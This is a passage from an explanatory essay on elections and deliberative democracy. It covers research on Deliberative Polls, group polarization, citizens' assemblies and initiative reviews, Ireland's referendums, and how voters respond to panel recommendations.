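| Bet in July 2021 (Trump will return by the end of August) | 14.9% | 14.5% |

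Only the first bet made a statistically significant difference, which suggests that about a fifth of the Republicans who predicted Trump would stay in office didn't really expect it. About half of those who blamed fraud said it had "definitely" decided the election, and half said "probably". The "definite" group mostly held to their answer in a second survey, averaging 0.91 on the scale from 0 to 1. Republicans who had been just as sure of Trump's earlier claim about millions of illegal votes in 2016 averaged only 0.64 when asked again.

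The evidence for sincerity is good but not conclusive. The participants were online volunteers, not a random sample of Americans, and the list method is imprecise enough to miss a gap of around 10 points. The bets test predictions about Trump's return, not belief in fraud. Some answers were probably careless, too: 7.6% of Democrats also predicted that he would be back by the end of August, and careless people won't change their answers for a bet. Still, Graham and Yair's results make it hard to dismiss the belief as mostly insincere.

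A sincere belief about an election can also depend on who won. Pew Research Center found that Trump's voters were far more satisfied with how officials ran the 2024 election, which he won, than with how they ran the 2020 election. The losers are therefore the hardest people for election officials to convince, and theirs is the consent that the procedural defence is meant to secure. If both sides agree before the vote on who will watch the count and what evidence would justify overturning it, they at least commit themselves while either could still win.

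## What deliberation changes in the people who deliberate

A vote records people's views as they stand on polling day. Many political theorists would prefer people to talk first, hoping that they will then vote with better-informed views, or at least with views that a voting rule can combine more easily.

Deliberation can have three different effects. People may pool information, as when a plumber tells the dam town that its water mains leak. They may change their preferences, as when a hotel owner hears what the reservoir would cost ratepayers and decides that the view isn't worth the expense. Or they may reach what Christian List calls meta-agreement, which is agreement on what the issue is about, though not on the best option. These effects need not occur together. Two residents could exchange every fact they know and keep their rankings, and a meeting could settle that the dam is a question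 of cost against reliability without anyone learning more about either.

### How a shared issue could prevent majority cycles

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, explain how meta-agreement could lead to single-peaked preferences, which rule out majority cycles. Their example is a choice between coal, gas and wind power, and it takes three steps:

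1. People settle on one dimension for the issue, here the trade-off between low cost and a clean environment.
2. They place the options in the same order along it. In the example, coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but dearer, and wind is cleaner and dearer still.
3. Each person picks a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it.

Suppose three voters begin with the rankings in the middle column.

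| Voter | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coal, gas, wind | Coal, gas, wind |
| 2 | Gas, wind, coal | Gas, wind, coal |
| 3 | Wind, coal, gas | Wind, gas, coal |

Before the discussion, majorities prefer coal to gas, gas to wind and wind to coal. Voter 3 then accepts that the issue is a trade-off between cost and cleanliness. She cares most about cleanliness, so she moves gas above coal in her ranking. Gas now beats both coal and wind by two votes to one, although each voter still has a different favourite.

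People can also arrive at single-peaked preferences with much less thought. If politicians' rankings already fit on one line, so will the rankings of citizens who copy the politicians they like.

#### The test

List and colleagues measure how close a group comes to single-peaked preferences. They find the ordering of the options that fits the most people, then divide the number of people it fits by the size of the group. A score of 1 means that one ordering fits everyone. The three voters above score 2/3 before their discussion, because any two of them fit a shared ordering, but no ordering fits all three. If nobody is indifferent between options, the lowest possible score is 2/3 with three options and 1/3 with four.

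The data come from nine Deliberative Polls, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin devised. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend discussing the subject in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same survey again. Participants in these nine polls ranked options on 13 issues, including power stations in Texas and the future of the British monarchy.

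| Public attention to the issue beforehand | Number of issues | Average score before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The average rise across all 13 issues was 0.101. The largest, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when residents of greater New Haven discussed whether their towns should share property-tax revenue. The options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. On average, the weekend made no difference on issues that had already received plenty of public attention.

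Agreement on first choices fell slightly on average and rose on only four issues, so people did not simply converge on the same favourite. An experiment within the New Haven poll makes it likely that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed tax sharing first and the other half discussed it second, and in each half most or all of the change came while they were discussing it.

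Learning seems to matter as well. Where the researchers had tested participants' knowledge, scores rose by 0.147 among those who knew most at the end of the weekend and by 0.052 among the rest. This is some evidence against mere copying, although the best-informed participants probably differed from the rest in other ways too.

The test is weaker evidence on whether deliberation removes majority cycles, because all 13 issues had a Condorcet winner before anybody had discussed them. Deliberation had a larger effect on which option would win, changing the Condorcet winner on eight of the 13. Australians who met before their 1999 referendum on becoming a republic at first favoured a directly elected president. By the end they favoured one appointed by parliament, which was the version on the ballot.

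#### Agreeing on the facts first

*On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) argues that meta-agreement may be harder to reach than agreement on a policy. To order the options the same way along a dimension, people must mean the same thing by the words that describe it and agree on the effects of each option. Many political disputes are about those effects. Everyone in the dam town may want a reliable water supply, but residents who disagree about future rainfall will rank a dam, a pond and new pipes differently on reliability.

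Ottonelli and Porello also think that meta-agreement leaves too little room for different outlooks. If "fairness against productivity" becomes the accepted dimension, anyone who values fairness has to appear opposed to productivity, and the view of someone who sees no conflict between them can't be placed on that dimension. Agreement on a policy leaves more room for different outlooks. For instance, feminists and liberals with very different ideas of equality have backed gender quotas, much as in Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements.

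This is a strong objection to the three steps as an explanation, but the measured results still stand. A group's score can rise without everybody agreeing on anything. The score depends only on how people rank the options, so it doesn't show whether they describe the issue in the same terms.

The last of the three steps is also open to question. Roy and Abou Zeid (2023), in *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences*, point out that two goods may be worth less together than either is alone. Suppose a street could be for cars only, for pedestrians only, or for both. Everyone can agree that the options differ in how much traffic they allow, but a resident can still reasonably rank the mixed street last because it is slow for drivers and unpleasant for walkers.

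#### Stubborn people in simulations

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rad and Roy (2021) found through computer simulations that deliberation can create majority cycles when people are strongly biased towards their own opinions. In their model, people take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, every listener adopts the ranking that best compromises between the speaker's and her own. A bias between 0 and 1 sets how much weight she gives her own.

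In a master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) repeated the simulations with 51 voters and three options. No cycles remained when the bias was below 0.73. But with one measure of the distance between rankings, a bias between about 0.73 and 0.85 could produce cycles in groups that had started without any.

The model's arithmetic suggests why. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options they order differently, so exact opposites, such as ABC and CBA, are 3 apart. A listener picks the ranking that minimises her bias times the squared distance from her old ranking, plus (1 − bias) times the squared distance from the speaker's. With a bias of 0.8 and a speaker whose ranking is the exact opposite of hers, the total is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 if she stays put and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 if she moves one step towards the speaker, so she moves.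 If the speaker is only 2 away, the total is 0.8 if she stays and 1 if she moves, so she stays.

Such people yield only to those whose ranking is the exact opposite of their own. Once no opposites are left, at most three of the six possible rankings survive. If these are neighbours, there is no cycle. If they are ABC, BCA and CAB, the rankings in Condorcet's example, there is a cycle unless a majority holds one of them.

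The simulations start with rankings drawn at random, which makes cycles more likely than in real electorates. The simulated people also announce conclusions without giving reasons, so they can't reach meta-agreement. The result is therefore more a warning about meetings in which people state their positions and bargain than about discussion in general.

### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known recent Deliberative Poll, held in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. There, 526 registered voters from across the United States discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants from a nationally representative panel, and all but three stayed to the end. A control group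 of 844 answered the same questions at about the same times but had no briefings or discussions.

Participants spent the weekend in mixed groups of about 13, each with a trained moderator. For each issue, a group discussed the arguments and agreed on questions to put to a panel of experts with opposing views. Neutral fact-checkers answered further questions. Nobody had to reach a consensus or vote in front of the others. Before and after the weekend, participants privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

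Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of one party started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of the other party started at the opposite end. Most members of each party who had a view leaned toward their own party's end.

| Proposal | Democrats' average rating, before and after | Republicans' average rating, before and after |
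|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3, then 2.4 | 7.1, then 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2, then 8.6 | 4.2, then 6.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3, then 6.3 | 3.3, then 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8, then 3.5 | 2.7, then 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, then 7.9 | 3.5, then 3.0 |

The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was statistically significant compared with the control group. That count includes the trade agreement, which both parties ended up favouring. The parties did not always meet in the middle. Republicans moved a long way on immigration and Democrats on expensive economic programmes, while the gap on the Green New Deal grew slightly.

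Participants who began at 0 or 10 moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals, and on every one they moved significantly more than control group members who began at the same extremes. The control group is needed for comparison because anyone who starts at the end of a scale can only move inwards.

Partisan dislike also fell. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of the Republican Party rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of the Democratic Party rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. These are large effects for a weekend, although a rating of 35 is still rather cold. Participants who had given the most extreme answers warmed the most, perhaps because they had the least prior contact with the other side.

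The weekend combined reading, discussion, experts and friendly meals, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier Deliberative Polls that separated these parts, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

#### A year later

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues questioned both groups again in 2020. By July, most of the shift in policy views had disappeared, and the rest was indistinguishable from changes in the control group.

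Voting intentions, however, differed widely between the groups. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this gap to a "civic awakening" among participants, who followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing, and had become better at naming the parties that controlled the House and the Senate.

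This explanation accounts for only a small part of the gap. The researchers estimate that the change in people's policy views over the weekend made them about 2 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Biden, and about 6 points more likely among those who started slightly left of centre. Greater interest, confidence and knowledge made people more likely to vote but had no significant effect on support for Biden at that stage. Even if 2% of all voters switched from Trump to Biden, Biden's lead would grow by only 4 points, whereas the two groups' leads differed by more than 24.

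#### Who came, and who chose the questions

Self-selection may explain part of the rest. Participants had to be willing to spend a long weekend in Dallas discussing politics with strangers, while the control group only had to fill in questionnaires. The two groups began with similar attitudes to people who disagreed with them, and they did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. The researchers also predicted participants' votes from their initial characteristics, including their opinions of Biden and Trump, and found that those who began slightly left of centre supported Biden more than predicted. These checks make it less likely that a difference in starting opinions was the cause, but they can't rule out that people who accept such an invitation are easier to persuade than people who would refuse it.

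The organisers also set the agenda. They took the five issues largely from an earlier survey of the public's priorities, and the 47 proposals from candidates and other policy makers. Participants could question experts about these proposals and rate them, but could not replace them with better ones in the final survey, so a weekend like this can help people judge their options without improving the options themselves.

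An advisory committee and experts from opposing sides checked the briefings for balance. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but they would have had difficulty noticing an argument that the briefings left out. Opinions moved left on four issues and right on the economy, so a uniform slant is unlikely, but a slant on a single issue remains possible. Similar results from researchers who had no part in developing the method would also be reassuring.

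### When discussion makes a group worse

Ordinary discussion often has the opposite effect. According to Sunstein's "law of group polarization", people who talk mostly with those who agree with them tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view. Fishkin and colleagues describe his two explanations. The group has more arguments to offer for its own side, so each member hears new reasons to go further. Members also compare themselves with one another and don't want to seem lukewarm.

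In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Liberal groups generally became more liberal and conservative groups more conservative, even in members' later anonymous answers. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another, but a report that the discussion had "built consensus" would be misleading about the state as a whole, because the liberal and conservative groups had moved further apart.

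People who become more extreme after deliberating are sometimes justified. If five farmers each have a different piece of good evidence for a drought, all of them should be surer after comparing notes. But a group can also grow surer after hearing the same weak evidence from five people.

#### Facts that only one person knows

Even people who want the same thing can fail to pool what they know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the most good points. Other groups were given what psychologists call a hidden profile, in which each member saw only some of that candidate's good points and a rival looked better. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him, although the four members together had all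 the facts.

One reason groups spend their time on what everybody already knows is probability. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, because any of them might raise it, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the information needed to identify it was divided among members than when every member had all of it.

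Starting with a show of hands makes matters worse. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who first learned one another's preferences paid less attention to the facts that followed. The two people in the urn example could work out everything from each other's conclusions only because each knew exactly how the other had reached them, which people in a town meeting rarely know.

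#### What the better discussions had in common

The Dallas and Colorado discussions differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. In Dallas, organisers mixed the groups at random, supplied arguments on both sides, had moderators draw out any nobody had raised, and kept final opinions private. In Colorado, like-minded people talked among themselves and tried to reach a joint answer.

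In a Finnish experiment, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä grouped people with similar views on immigration and gave them briefings, moderators and rules for discussion. Opponents of immigration became somewhat more tolerant, even though they had talked only with other opponents. Good procedure may therefore make up for a lack of differing views in a group, at least on immigration.

A 2025 comparison of 22 deliberative forums found that participants' reasoning improved less where they expected to vote at the end. People who expect a vote may start counting allies when they could still be learning. The comparison can't establish that expecting a vote caused the difference, because organisers may hold votes on subjects that are harder to discuss. If the effect is real, a town could let a group study the dam without asking it for a verdict and leave the vote to the residents.

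### Discussion as a guarantee against bad results

Computer scientists have studied how badly a voting rule can go wrong when it uses only people's rankings, and whether discussion in small groups can improve the worst case.

Analyses of metric distortion represent how bad an option is for a voter as a distance, as if everyone were choosing the site of a clinic. The best option has the lowest total distance from the voters. A voting rule that doesn't use the distances may choose another option. The rule's metric distortion is the highest possible ratio of the chosen option's total distance to the best option's, so a distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always chooses the best option.

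Suppose a clinic could stand at either end of a street 2 kilometres long. Half the residents live at the east end and half live a step west of the middle, so the vote is tied. If the west end wins the tie-break, residents travel 1.5 kilometres on average, three times the 0.5 kilometres they would travel to the east end. Breaking ties in favour of the east doesn't help, because the mirror image of this street produces the same tied vote. No rule that uses only rankings, without drawing lots, can guarantee a distortion below 3. Rules that draw lots can do better on average, but none can guarantee less than about 2.11.

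When a resident from the east end talks with one from the middle, they find that their combined distance is 2 + 1 = 3 kilometres to the west end and 0 + 1 = 1 kilometre to the east end, so they recommend the east end. Every mixed pair reaches the same conclusion, which breaks the tie. Their recommendation reflects how much each of them cares, which a ranking leaves out.

In 2025 Ashish Goel, Mohak Goyal and Kamesh Munagala proved that combining the conclusions of groups of three brings the distortion below 3, and that groups of four bring it below 2.11. Larger groups can bring it arbitrarily close to 1, and the group size needed depends on how close, not on the number of options. In 2026 Munagala and other colleagues studied a method that, for every two options, pairs people who disagree about them, lets each pair talk, and counts the pairs' conclusions alongside ordinary votes. They proved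 that this achieves a distortion of 3 with a rule that uses only two-way contests. Without discussion, such rules cannot do better than about 3.11.

The proofs assume that each small group finds the option with the lowest total cost to its members. To do that, people must report their costs honestly, measure them on a common scale, and care about the other members' costs as much as their own. Arrow thought that measuring them on a common scale was meaningless. The theorems also concern the worst case, so a lower distortion doesn't mean that the typical decision improves by the same amount.

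Voting methods that add up people's expected gains also assume that people know how each option would affect them. A farmer and a hotel owner with opposite weather forecasts would each honestly report an expected gain from the dam, so the method would recommend building it. They would have to resolve their disagreement about the weather before adding up their gains could protect the town.

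## Carrying a small panel's findings to a whole electorate

Suppose 24 residents of the dam town, eight from each group, spend a week with the rainfall records and agree on a forecast. If only these 24 voted, they would reject the dam, as they would under any forecast they shared. But thousands of other residents, whose beliefs haven't changed, will vote too.

A panel like this is called a minipublic. It is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, that studies an issue and reports its views. It can reach everybody else by writing a guide for voters, recommending a yes or no vote, or drafting a proposal for a referendum. The town could also try to have all its residents deliberate.

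The first two routes depend heavily on how many people notice. The dam has two thirds of the vote, so it loses only if more than a sixth of all voters, or a quarter of its supporters, switch to opposing it. If 40% of voters on each side read the panel's guide, more than 62.5% of the supporters who read it would have to switch. If only 23% read it, the dam would pass even if the guide persuaded every supporter who did.

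### The Citizens' Initiative Review

Voters often need help understanding what a measure would do, which is simpler than forecasting its effects. In 2003, Initiative 841 asked voters in Washington State to repeal workplace ergonomics rules, so a yes was a vote against the rules. *When Good Voters Make Bad Policies* (Gastil, Reedy and Wells, 2007) describes a poll in the state's largest county just before the election. About three quarters of those who had decided how to vote were unsure whether the measure would repeal the rules or keep them. Roughly one supporter in six thought it would introduce the rules. About 90% could give an argument for their own side, but fewer than half could recall one from the other side.

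The reformers Ned Crosby and Pat Benn proposed the Citizens' Initiative Review as a remedy. Oregon tried it in 2010 and made it a regular part of state elections in 2011. Gastil (2017), in *How a Citizens' Initiative Review Can Improve Elections Where Voters Directly Decide*, sets out how it works:

1. Organisers draw 20 to 24 voters by lot, in proportions that resemble the electorate.
2. The panel spends three to five days on one ballot measure. It questions campaigners from both sides and independent experts, and can often pick further witnesses from a list.
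3. Members compare the rival claims in small groups.
4. They write a one-page Citizens' Statement, with their main findings and the best arguments for and against.
5. The state prints the page in its official voters' pamphlet, which arrives at about the same time as the postal ballot.

A panel costs about $75,000, or roughly three cents per registered voter in Oregon, but the law provided no money and donations ran short. Gastil writes in *Can Voters Trust Each Other?* that, as of 2022, Oregon had held no official panel since the 2016 election.

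### What readers learn, and how many people read

In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) pooled survey experiments on 13 of these panels, held in five states between 2010 and 2018. Each experiment ran in the month before an election and used registered voters who had not yet voted or seen the official guide. The experiments randomly assigned voters to read the panel's statement, the official guide, or nothing. Voters then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true and said how sure they were. A confident correct answer scored 2, a confident wrong one −2, and "don't know" 0. The data include 10,872 people and 67,120 scores on 82 claims.

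Reading increased the share of confident correct answers. Among white respondents, the share was about 10 percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers, and among Hispanic respondents it was about seven points higher. Asian and black respondents also gained slightly less than white respondents. Men and women gained equally, and age, schooling and interest in politics made no significant difference. An earlier analysis of the data, *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), found that Democrats and Republicans learned about the same amount.

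Ársælsson and Gastil could not explain the ethnic gap. Minority respondents knew as much as white ones beforehand, and their slightly lower faith in public discussion did not account for the difference. They may have doubted that a panel from a mostly white state would share their concerns, but this is only a guess, because the statement doesn't describe the panel's ethnic makeup.

The experiments tested people on claims taken from the statements, soon after they had read them. The results are therefore good evidence that voters understand and believe such a page, but weaker evidence that they remember it when they vote. Most of the ballot measures were also fairly technical. A page of findings might have less effect on a subject like abortion, where people disagree about more than the facts.

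In surveys between 2012 and 2016, 51–54% of Oregon voters had heard of the Review, and about two fifths said they had read its statement in the pamphlet. If reading the statement raises the share of confident correct answers by 10 points, the gain across the electorate is about 4 points.

A Swiss trial reached fewer people. Heimann, Gut and colleagues (2024), in *Demoscan Aargau*, describe a panel of 21 that met over two weekends before a 2023 vote on climate policy in the canton of Aargau. The organisers posted the panel's flyer to 13,610 voters in two municipalities, then surveyed residents there and in two comparison municipalities. Only 23.4% of respondents in the first two said they had read the flyer. Readers understood the proposal better, and their political views had less influence on what they thought it contained. Heimann and Kübler, in *Unveiling the impact of a Citizens' Initiative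 Review statement*, report that reading the flyer raised knowledge more than reading the official booklet did.

These people chose to read the flyer, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who reads flyers. Reading it had no detectable effect on how people voted, and there was no sign of higher turnout. The flyer gave three arguments on each side and no recommendation, so this needn't count against it. Understanding a proposal better may give people better reasons for the vote they were going to cast anyway.

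### Deferring to people nobody elected

A panel that recommends how to vote asks more of the public than one that supplies facts. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that voters who follow the recommendation would be deferring blindly. They did not choose the panel's members and can't remove them. The members may have been a fair sample of the public at first, but if deliberation changed their minds, they no longer think like the rest of the public. A voter who wasn't on the panel then has little reason to assume that she would have reached the same conclusion.

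The usual argument for giving voters a panel's findings is that the panel can serve as a "trusted information proxy", a phrase from Mark Warren and John Gastil. Busy voters already rely on newspapers, parties and friends for information. Panel members have had more time than these voters, have heard both sides, and aren't running for office. Gastil compares the panel's statement to a map that warns drivers of hazards. The panel has no power over the result, so voters still make the decision.

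This answer works well for a guide but less well for a recommendation. Suppose the town's panel settles on a 90% chance of dry decades and votes 16 to 8 against the dam, with its eight farmers in favour. A farmer who followed the majority would vote against her own interests, because at 90% the dam is worth +0.4 to her. A hotel owner who learned only the forecast would see that the dam was worth −4.4 to him and change sides. Both can use the forecast, but the panel's verdict mixes it with other people's interests.

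A small panel's verdict can also depend on who happens to be selected. Suppose that 55% of the public would oppose a measure if everybody deliberated. A random panel of 23 would come out in favour about 31% of the time, and one of 101 about 16% of the time. With 1,001 members the risk falls below 0.1%, but few organisers can afford that. A vote of 20 to 3 is much better evidence of what an informed public would think than a vote of 12 to 11, so a panel should publish its vote count with any recommendation.

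Voters don't seem to defer to panels very readily in any case. In 2010 an Oregon panel came out strongly against a sentencing measure, partly because it could have put teenagers in prison for many years for "sexting". The measure passed with about 57% of the vote. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger report in *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* that people in the United States, Ireland and Finland like minipublics moderately well but are very reluctant to give them binding power. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien explain in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders are more supportive when they see the members as "people like them". That is a reason to trust the panel's motives, but it doesn't answer Lafont's question about the panel's changed opinions.

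A Swiss study tests more directly whether a panel's advice shifts opinion. In 2024 the organisers invited 27,000 residents to join a national assembly and drew 100 members by lot from those who volunteered, according to the University of Zurich's *Neue Impulse für Gesundheitsförderung und Prävention*. The members discussed rising healthcare costs over three weekends and four online meetings. Heimann and Veri then designed an experiment, described in *Deliberation Beyond the Room*, that shows other citizens the assembly's real recommendations with arguments for and against. It varies whether the advice appears to come from the assembly or from parliament, whether the surrounding debate is civil, and whether a large or a narrow majority backed the proposal. It measures support for the policies and how well people reason about them.

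If support rises equally whoever gives the advice, people are probably responding to the arguments. If it rises only when the assembly gives the advice, they are responding to the source, which is closer to what worries Lafont. The organisers scheduled their full report for the second half of 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Swiss citizens assembly wants sugar tax*, so this experiment isn't yet evidence for either side.

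### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

Ireland has gone further and put the subjects of its assemblies to a national vote. But the government drafts the ballot wording and parliament approves it, so they, rather than the assembly, are the agenda setters.

| Referendum | What the assembly recommended | What the ballot proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, May 2018 | Replace the constitutional ban with a power for parliament to legislate | The same, in substance | 66.4% yes |
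| Family, March 2024 | Protect family life outside marriage too | Recognise families founded on "other durable relationships" | 67.7% no |
| Care, March 2024 | Oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community | The state would "strive" to support care within families | 73.9% no |

Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum closely followed the proposal of its citizens' assembly. In 2017, 87% of the assembly's members voted against keeping the constitution's existing article on abortion in full, and 57% wanted to replace it with one that expressly let parliament decide. A parliamentary committee preferred to delete the article outright, but the government returned to the assembly's idea when it wrote the referendum text. The government also published an outline of the law it would pass, with abortion available on request up to 12 weeks, so voters had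 a fair idea of what a yes vote would lead to.

In 2024 the text on care departed furthest from the assembly's advice. Like the assembly's version, the ballot text removed a 1937 passage about women's duties in the home. But its wording, "strive", was a weaker promise than the assembly's "reasonable measures", and it left out care in the wider community. Some carers and disabled people campaigned against it for these reasons. They could vote for the weaker text or to keep the 1937 one, but not for what the assembly had asked for.

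The family amendment kept to the assembly's aim but used the term "durable relationships", which no law defined. Voters had to guess which relationships the courts would call durable, much as British voters in 2016 had to guess what leaving the European Union would mean.

Three votes are too few to show that the 2024 proposals failed because the government had watered them down. The proposal that departed further from the assembly's recommendations did lose by more, but the family proposal also lost heavily despite being fairly faithful to them. The votes were also on different subjects, and turnout was 64% in 2018 and 44% in 2024. Many people who voted no may have disliked the assembly's aims as well as the government's wording.

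A panel's proposal can also reach the ballot unchanged and still fail because it needs more than a simple majority. In 2005, British Columbia held a referendum on a new electoral system exactly as a citizens' assembly had designed it. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote but needed 60%.

### When governments ignore the advice

Governments more often receive a panel's recommendations and pick the ones they like. France's climate convention of 150 citizens produced 149 proposals. By one count, the government rejected 53% of them and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%.

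Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) found in *Scaling Up?*, published in *Political Studies*, that a panel's benefits largely vanish in such cases. They asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, then described to each participant an imaginary decision that went against their view. In some versions, a citizens' assembly had advised on the decision. Either parliament or voters in a referendum made the final choice. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

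| Feature of the process | Effect on fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly, whose advice prevailed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly, whose advice was overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| A referendum, compared with parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

When the assembly was overruled, about half of the gain in fairness remained, but the gain in acceptance almost disappeared. Whether politicians or voters overruled it made no significant difference. Every participant was given a decision they opposed, so when the assembly's advice was followed, the assembly had disagreed with them. That disagreement may have made some people doubt their own opinion and accept the decision more readily. Most of the benefit was among people with little trust in politicians.

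Ignoring a panel's recommendations may seem less fair to the public than never holding a panel. In a 2020 experiment, 3,102 people in Flanders read invented news stories about transport spending. On a seven-point scale, they rated the process 0.64 points fairer than one without a panel when the government adopted both of the panel's recommendations, and 0.64 points less fair when it adopted neither. Adopting only one also seemed to lower the rating slightly. The participants were volunteers, better educated and more interested in politics than most people, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole population.

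The Irish experiment compared consulting an assembly with taking no outside advice, which may overstate the benefit of assemblies. The Flemish experiment also compared a panel with a government that had consulted experts and interest groups widely, and the results were much the same. Later evidence is less favourable to panels. Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, compared assemblies with five other sources of advice in an experiment with 2,376 people. Assemblies made decisions seem more legitimate, but experts and written consultations had a larger effect. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation?*, found that a panel did no better than a process open to anyone who wanted to take part.

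In Graham's experiment, no kind of advice made a referendum seem more legitimate. The Irish data fit this result better than they first appear to. An assembly whose advice prevailed raised fairness ratings by 1.24 points when parliament decided and by only about 0.64 when voters did, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Perhaps people who already have a vote care less about a panel's approval. If so, the best reason to hold a panel before a referendum is to inform the voters.

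Some politicians object to panels for the opposite reason, that governments might listen to them too much. In November 2025, *Citizens' Assemblies Strengthen Parliaments* (Löw-Beer, 2025) reported that the German parliament was to disband its citizens' assemblies unit. The parliament's president, Julia Klöckner, argued that assemblies diminish its power. Löw-Beer replies that they can give parliament direction when it is stuck.

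### Letting everybody deliberate

The effects of panels are clearest in the people who sit on them. *The Impact of Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* (Wappenhans, Clemm and colleagues, 2024) compared 435 Germans who attended assemblies alongside their members of parliament with 2,748 people from the same six districts. Attendees came to trust politics more, felt more able to influence it and took part in it more. They also seemed to become less receptive to conspiracy theories, especially when politicians from several parties attended.

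These gains don't seem to spread by themselves. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*, a study of Lisbon's citizens' assembly, found that two days of meetings increased members' knowledge and their sense that politicians would listen. It found no evidence that these effects spread to other people.

One answer is to give everyone the same experience as the panel. In 2004 Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole United States would meet in small groups shortly before an election. The practical obstacle is the number of meetings. The German assemblies had around 25 people each, according to the Berlin University Alliance, so Germany's roughly 60 million voters would need about 2.4 million weekend meetings, each with trained staff.

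Software could replace some of the staff. In 2021 a national sample of 962 Americans discussed climate and energy by video in 104 groups, with an automated moderator. It queued speakers for 45-second turns, prompted people who had said nothing and stepped in when someone was abusive. It left some judgments to the group, for instance by asking members to vote on whether they had covered the arguments on both sides. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people at earlier events had rated human moderators.

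Opinions shifted much as they had at the face-to-face weekend in Dallas. On 22 of the 27 most polarized questions, participants' views changed significantly compared with those of a control group of 661. Republican support for many proposals to act on climate change rose from about 35% to 55% or more, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power stations. None of the groups had a human moderator, so the trial can't show whether the software did as well as a person would have with the same people and subject.

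The researchers questioned both groups again in October 2022, before the midterm elections. Taking part had no strong effect by itself on which party people wanted to control Congress, but it tied that choice more closely to their view of climate change. Among those who called climate the most important issue for their vote, participants were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to want a Democratic Congress. Among those who considered it unimportant, participants were 23 points less likely to want one. The researchers found no such pattern for crime or the state of democracy, which the groups had not discussed.

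They interpret this as deliberative voting, in which people connect what they concluded about an issue with how they vote. It is encouraging that any trace remained after a year. But the discussions came before people reported how much climate mattered to them, and may have changed their answers. Participants who still called it unimportant had heard the whole case and rejected it, while people in the control group who said the same may never have thought about it. These two groups could vote differently even if the discussions changed nobody's vote.

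An automated moderator also does nothing to persuade people to take part. In Aargau, the organisers wrote to 3,000 residents to fill about 20 places, and 125 volunteered. If the whole canton had been invited and had responded at the same rate, about 96% of its voters would not have volunteered.

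## Making better options before the vote

Even if every voter in the dam town accepted the same forecast, a ballot that offered only the dam or nothing would bring no new water. For a better result, somebody has to think of another option and get it onto the ballot.

### The argument from partial proposals

Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American speaker on how societies coordinate, thinks most public decisions go wrong during drafting. His argument has four steps:

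1. Somebody drafts a proposal to serve one concern, such as clean air.
2. The proposal harms something that other people care about.
3. Those people oppose it, so the vote is close and the losers try to undo the result.
4. Drafters should therefore find out first what everybody cares about, rework the proposal to suit, and hold the vote last.

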